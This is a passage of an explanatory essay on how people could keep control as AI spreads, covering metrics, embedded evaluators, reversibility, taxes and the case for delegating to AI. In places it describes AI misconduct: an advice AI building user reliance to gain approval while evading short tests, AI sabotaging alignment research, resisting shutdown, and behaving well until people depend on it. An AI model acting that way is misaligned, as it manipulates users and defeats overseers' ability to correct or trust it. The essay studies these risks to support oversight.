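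A test like this would still not explain why a reviewer let an error through. To find out, the office could ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and keep those records from their managers. If this had been done in Poland, a clerk who privately chose the right profile and then approved the wrong one would have shown that the problem was fear or pressure rather than a lack of knowledge. More training wouldn't have helped that clerk, who needed a manager willing to accept a different answer from the machine's.

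## How could people keep real control, and should they always want to?

A remedy for losing control to AI has to fit the cause. People may lack information about what is happening, leverage over those in charge, a way to act together, or the ability to undo an earlier decision. No proposal so far deals with all four problems, and Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Several partial remedies exist, and some are already under way.

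### Measuring human influence

Good measurements would inform people while they still had the leverage to act. For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For politics, they would track how complex laws are, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them, and how well ordinary democratic methods still change outcomes.

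Most of these indicators measure how much AI does rather than how much control people have lost. A company whose AI makes 90% of its decisions may still have a board that could reverse any of them.

*Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) offers an index that rates AI companies on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. The index could help a city choose a supplier, but a company can consult widely and still sell a product that leaves its customers dependent.

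In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) count coalitions instead. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter together, and minimal if it needs all of them to do so. A board of five that decides by simple majority has ten minimal coalitions of three. If AI systems held two of the seats, nine of the ten would include an AI. If they held three, one of the ten would contain no people. The worst case in the model is a single minimal coalition that decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as military decisions.

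Applying this method to the pump firm's charter would reveal no problem, since any three directors can still outvote the other two. Anyone using it would first have to work out who really decides. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles. He and Moon are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decisions.

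A more direct measure comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. It counts, roughly, how many different goals a person could reach:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals g, and V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The result is in bits, so someone who is certain to get whichever of eight outcomes they choose has 3 bits of power.

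To calculate V, an analyst needs a model of the world that contains the possible situations, the actions open to each person and to the AI, and the probability that each combination of actions leads to each new situation. The analyst also needs a list of goals the person might have, but doesn't need to know which of them the person actually has. Finally, the analyst has to make assumptions about how often the person acts out of habit, how well they choose when they don't, and what they expect other people to do.

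The two boards that wanted to expand their factories illustrate the measure. If the only possible goals are expansion and no expansion, and ζ is 2, the board with a deputy can get expansion with probability 0.95 and stop it with probability 0.90, so it has log₂(0.95² + 0.90²), or 0.78 bits, out of a possible 1. The pump firm's board can also get expansion with probability 0.95, but it can stop it with probability only 0.10, so it has −0.13 bits. The measure therefore reveals a loss of control that can't be seen in the charter.

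Oddly, though, a board that was certain to get expansion and could never stop it would score 0 on this measure, slightly more than the pump firm's board, despite having even less control. This is because, with ζ at 2, both certainty and choice raise the score.

Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as a goal for an AI system to pursue, not as a way to monitor a country. Nobody has a reliable model of everything that 60 million people could bring about, and the score depends on which goals the analyst lists. For now the measure is more practical for a single decision, like the board's.

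### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An AI company knows far more about its unreleased models than voters or regulators do. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a safety lab, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. It adds that the danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but both points seem right.

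In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like an employee's. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would run pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on terms that differ from Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
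|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can withhold | It can require redactions of certain sensitive information | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits on their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot covering OpenAI's own alignment tests.

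The right to redact can matter a great deal, even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and did. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

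In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Because the pilot is voluntary, OpenAI could also choose not to renew it, so a legal right of access would be more secure.

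Embedding evaluators in an AI company costs it little money but risks leaks. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But evaluators who want to be invited back still have a reason not to upset the company. They can also only report what they find, so someone else needs the power to act on it. And from inside the company, they can't easily see how schools, firms and ministries are coming to depend on its models.

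### Limiting reliance on advice

People who never form their own judgement have nothing to compare an adviser's judgement with. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only talk to a person, who is always free to ignore it. Someone who asks for driving directions and finds them usually right might stop checking them, and a year later be unable to find the way alone.

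In the model, the advice determines a share ε of what the person does. After each round, the share becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the AI's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05 (both invented), someone who starts out fully independent follows the advice 54% of the time after ten rounds, and eventually about 67% of the time.

An AI that is rewarded whenever the person approves of its answer may get the most reward by first building the person's reliance on it, then gaining more approval later. This works only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one of Oberman's examples, the AI's best strategy is simply to answer if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but to build reliance if it lasts sixteen. A test with short sessions would therefore miss the problem. Checking each piece of advice could miss it too, because the AI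 can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

Oberman finds that a fixed cap on an AI's influence limits how much control a person can lose, and that erasing the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to make the person rely on it. Neither measure restores control the person has already lost. Boudreaux told RAND that he sets out his own ideas before asking an AI anything, which works somewhat like a cap. All of these measures mean giving up some good advice. Many users would also probably prefer an assistant that remembers them, so a company that erased its AI's memory might lose customers to one that didn't.

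### Keeping decisions reversible

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI. The AI systems in charge might not agree to return them, people might have lost the skills to make them, and removing AI from everything it had become part of would be costly and complex.

Putting an expiry date on a delegated power helps because the power then ends unless people vote to renew it, whereas normally they would have to vote to end it. Parliament used this method after 1689, when it funded the army for only short periods at a time. Augustus also received his frontier provinces for a fixed term, but the Senate kept renewing it until he died. English kings had no other way to pay for an army, whereas Augustus would still have had the legions if the Senate had refused. Similarly, a city that lets an AI system allocate its housing for three years can refuse to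 renew the arrangement only if it has another way to run the housing office.

The city might switch the system off for one week a year and have its staff do the work, which would show whether they can manage without it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and keep the experts and knowledge they would need to do so.

The more productive AI is compared with people, the more output is lost in a practice run without it. If people produce a tenth as much as the AI, a week without it reduces the year's output by about 1.7%. A successful week is also weak evidence that people could manage for a year, because staff can put off difficult cases until the system returns. Experts who are kept on need a salary and enough real work to maintain their skills. A company that pays for all this may lose business to one that doesn't, unless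 a rule requires both to do so.

An AI system also has to let people take the work back. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

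If the code works, it will prevent a model from resisting shutdown, but it won't help people who find shutting the model down too expensive. Suppose a fault appears in an AI system that runs a country's payments. If nobody stops the system, the fault is equally likely to cause any amount of damage up to £100 million. The operators can see how much damage the fault would cause, and they stop the system only if stopping it would cost less.

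| Cost of stopping | Chance that the operators stop the system | Average value of the right to stop, per fault |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | 90% | £40.5 million |
| £50 million | 50% | £12.5 million |
| £90 million | 10% | £0.5 million |
| £100 million or more | 0% | Nothing |

The operators have the same right in every row, but it becomes almost useless as they depend more on the system. They could make stopping less disruptive by dividing the system so they can switch off one region at a time, or by keeping another supplier's system ready to take over. A second AI system would keep payments running, but it might have the same fault as the first, and it wouldn't put people back in charge if nobody understood either system.

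### Sharing the income and slowing the pace

People also need enough leverage to make others listen. Giving citizens company shares, as Trammell and Ho discuss, would provide some leverage. But somebody has to pay for the shares, and the voting rights would achieve little if managers could ignore the votes or if most citizens sold their shares.

Governments could also tax AI. *Position* (2026) recommends a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government could repeal the tax. It is more likely to last if it pays for something voters would fight to keep, such as a regular payment to every household, and if their votes still count when repeal is considered.

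Taxes can raise money without making anyone's work more necessary. If an AI does for £1 what a person does for £20, a 10% tax raises the AI's price to £1.10 and saves nobody's job. The tax would have to be 1,900% to make the person competitive, and companies would try hard to avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues expect such evasion wherever a rule sacrifices a lot of value, and regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

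A slower pace would give people more time to try the other remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation that would make leading AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

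A company that waits alone may fall behind, but a legal requirement would make its competitors wait too. The faster AI was improving, the more a fixed wait would slow it down. If each generation of models took six months to build, a 90-day wait per generation would stretch four generations from two years to about three. If each took one month, the same wait would make progress four times slower.

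The wait would also delay useful inventions, and companies in countries without such a law could overtake those that obeyed it. Ninety days may be long enough to test a model, but not to find out whether firms that use it will stop training beginners. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable because Anthropic could probably meet the requirements more easily than a small newcomer, although the wait would slow Anthropic down too.

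### Should people hand over decisions to AI?

Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI could be the right choice if the AI is well aligned with human interests. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a better decision-maker might give them more of what they want. Insisting on human decisions could then be like letting a ten-year-old make a country's big decisions.

The foundry example supports part of this argument. The board got 0.87 with a good manager and only 0.50 without one, so it would have done much worse by refusing to delegate. But it could still have investigated for itself or replaced the manager, so the example doesn't show that people with good reason to delegate decisions should also give up the power to take them back.

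Davidson also thinks that people can deal with many gradual problems as they appear. It makes sense to prepare now for a sudden takeover, because it might leave no time to respond. A gradual loss of control would give people years to study what was happening, with much better AI to help them, and if everyone were heading for ruin, everyone would have a strong reason to prevent it. Davidson adds that slightly misaligned AI may not stay that way for long. If it is good enough to help with alignment research, its successors should be better aligned, but if it sabotages the research, the danger is the more familiar one of AI that seeks power.

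This is a good argument about problems that people notice and can still fix, but noticing is not always enough. Anyone can look up the US federal minimum wage, yet Congress has let it lose value since 2009. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to rescue collapsing industries while people's economic influence slowly declines. It therefore seems sensible to start early on whatever will become harder later, such as keeping experts in practice, and to wait before writing detailed rules for an economy nobody has seen yet.

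### Is losing control bad in itself?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a peaceful loss of human control need not be bad. The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people benefited. AI systems might also have interests that matter morally. If they do, Barnett sees no good reason to put human welfare first at all costs. He compares this to children growing up and pursuing their own goals, which we don't consider bad.

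Barnett expects the law to protect people from more powerful AI systems. Any individual today is much weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear of the rest of society, and pensioners can live on their property and savings without working. One reader asked in reply whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitats.

Human laws protect the weak partly because everyone might need protection one day, and partly because the people who enforce the laws live under them too. AI systems might uphold property rights for their own benefit and protect human property as a side effect. But people would then be relying on the AI systems never finding a rule that suited them better.

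Some people would object to being in this position even if they were rich and nobody ever harmed them. Philip Pettit, who also gave the example of the man waving at traffic, argues that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. Oberman's measure of power follows the same idea, since it counts only what a person could secure no matter what the AI said.

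Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes a political version of this objection in *All Watched Over* (2026). Amodei had suggested, very tentatively, that AI systems might one day give people resources based on what the systems judged worth rewarding. Barak thinks this looks like a benevolent dictatorship. He argues that the United States has thrived because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints, and that nobody, not even an AI with a good character, should have a monopoly on intelligence. He also warns that governments have often used real dangers, such as Soviet spies, to justify taking away people's freedoms.

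Barak accepts that AI is moving towards larger and more expensive data centres, which favour a few owners. He insists that people can still choose a less centralised future, but doesn't explain how competing companies and countries would agree on one.

People's agreement to a handover may not make it acceptable, because agreement under competitive pressure is weak evidence of what they want. According to Kulveit and colleagues, those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. Suppose two pump firms earn £10 million each if both boards keep control. If only one board hands over control to AI, its firm earns £14 million and the other earns £2 million. If both do, each earns £8 million. Each board does better by handing over control whatever the other does, so both agree to it and both end up worse off. If the boards could have voted on a rule that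 bound both firms, they would have chosen to keep control.

Competition also affects which jobs people take and what prices they accept, and we don't usually say that this makes their consent worthless. A permanent handover is different because nobody could correct it if it turned out to be a mistake, and later generations would never have a choice.

Permanence matters even to someone who expects the handover to go well. Suppose it has a 90% chance of making people better off by 20 units and a 10% chance of making them worse off by 100. On average they gain 8, so a permanent handover is better than none. If they could try it first and reverse a bad result after losing only 5, they would gain 17.5 on average. Being able to reverse it adds 9.5, which is more than the 8 they gain from a permanent handover.

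Refusing every handover would also be a mistake in this example, since people would miss out on the 17.5. But the trial helps only if a bad result shows up while people can still reverse the handover. An AI system that behaved well until people depended on it, as in Christiano's scenario, would pass the trial.
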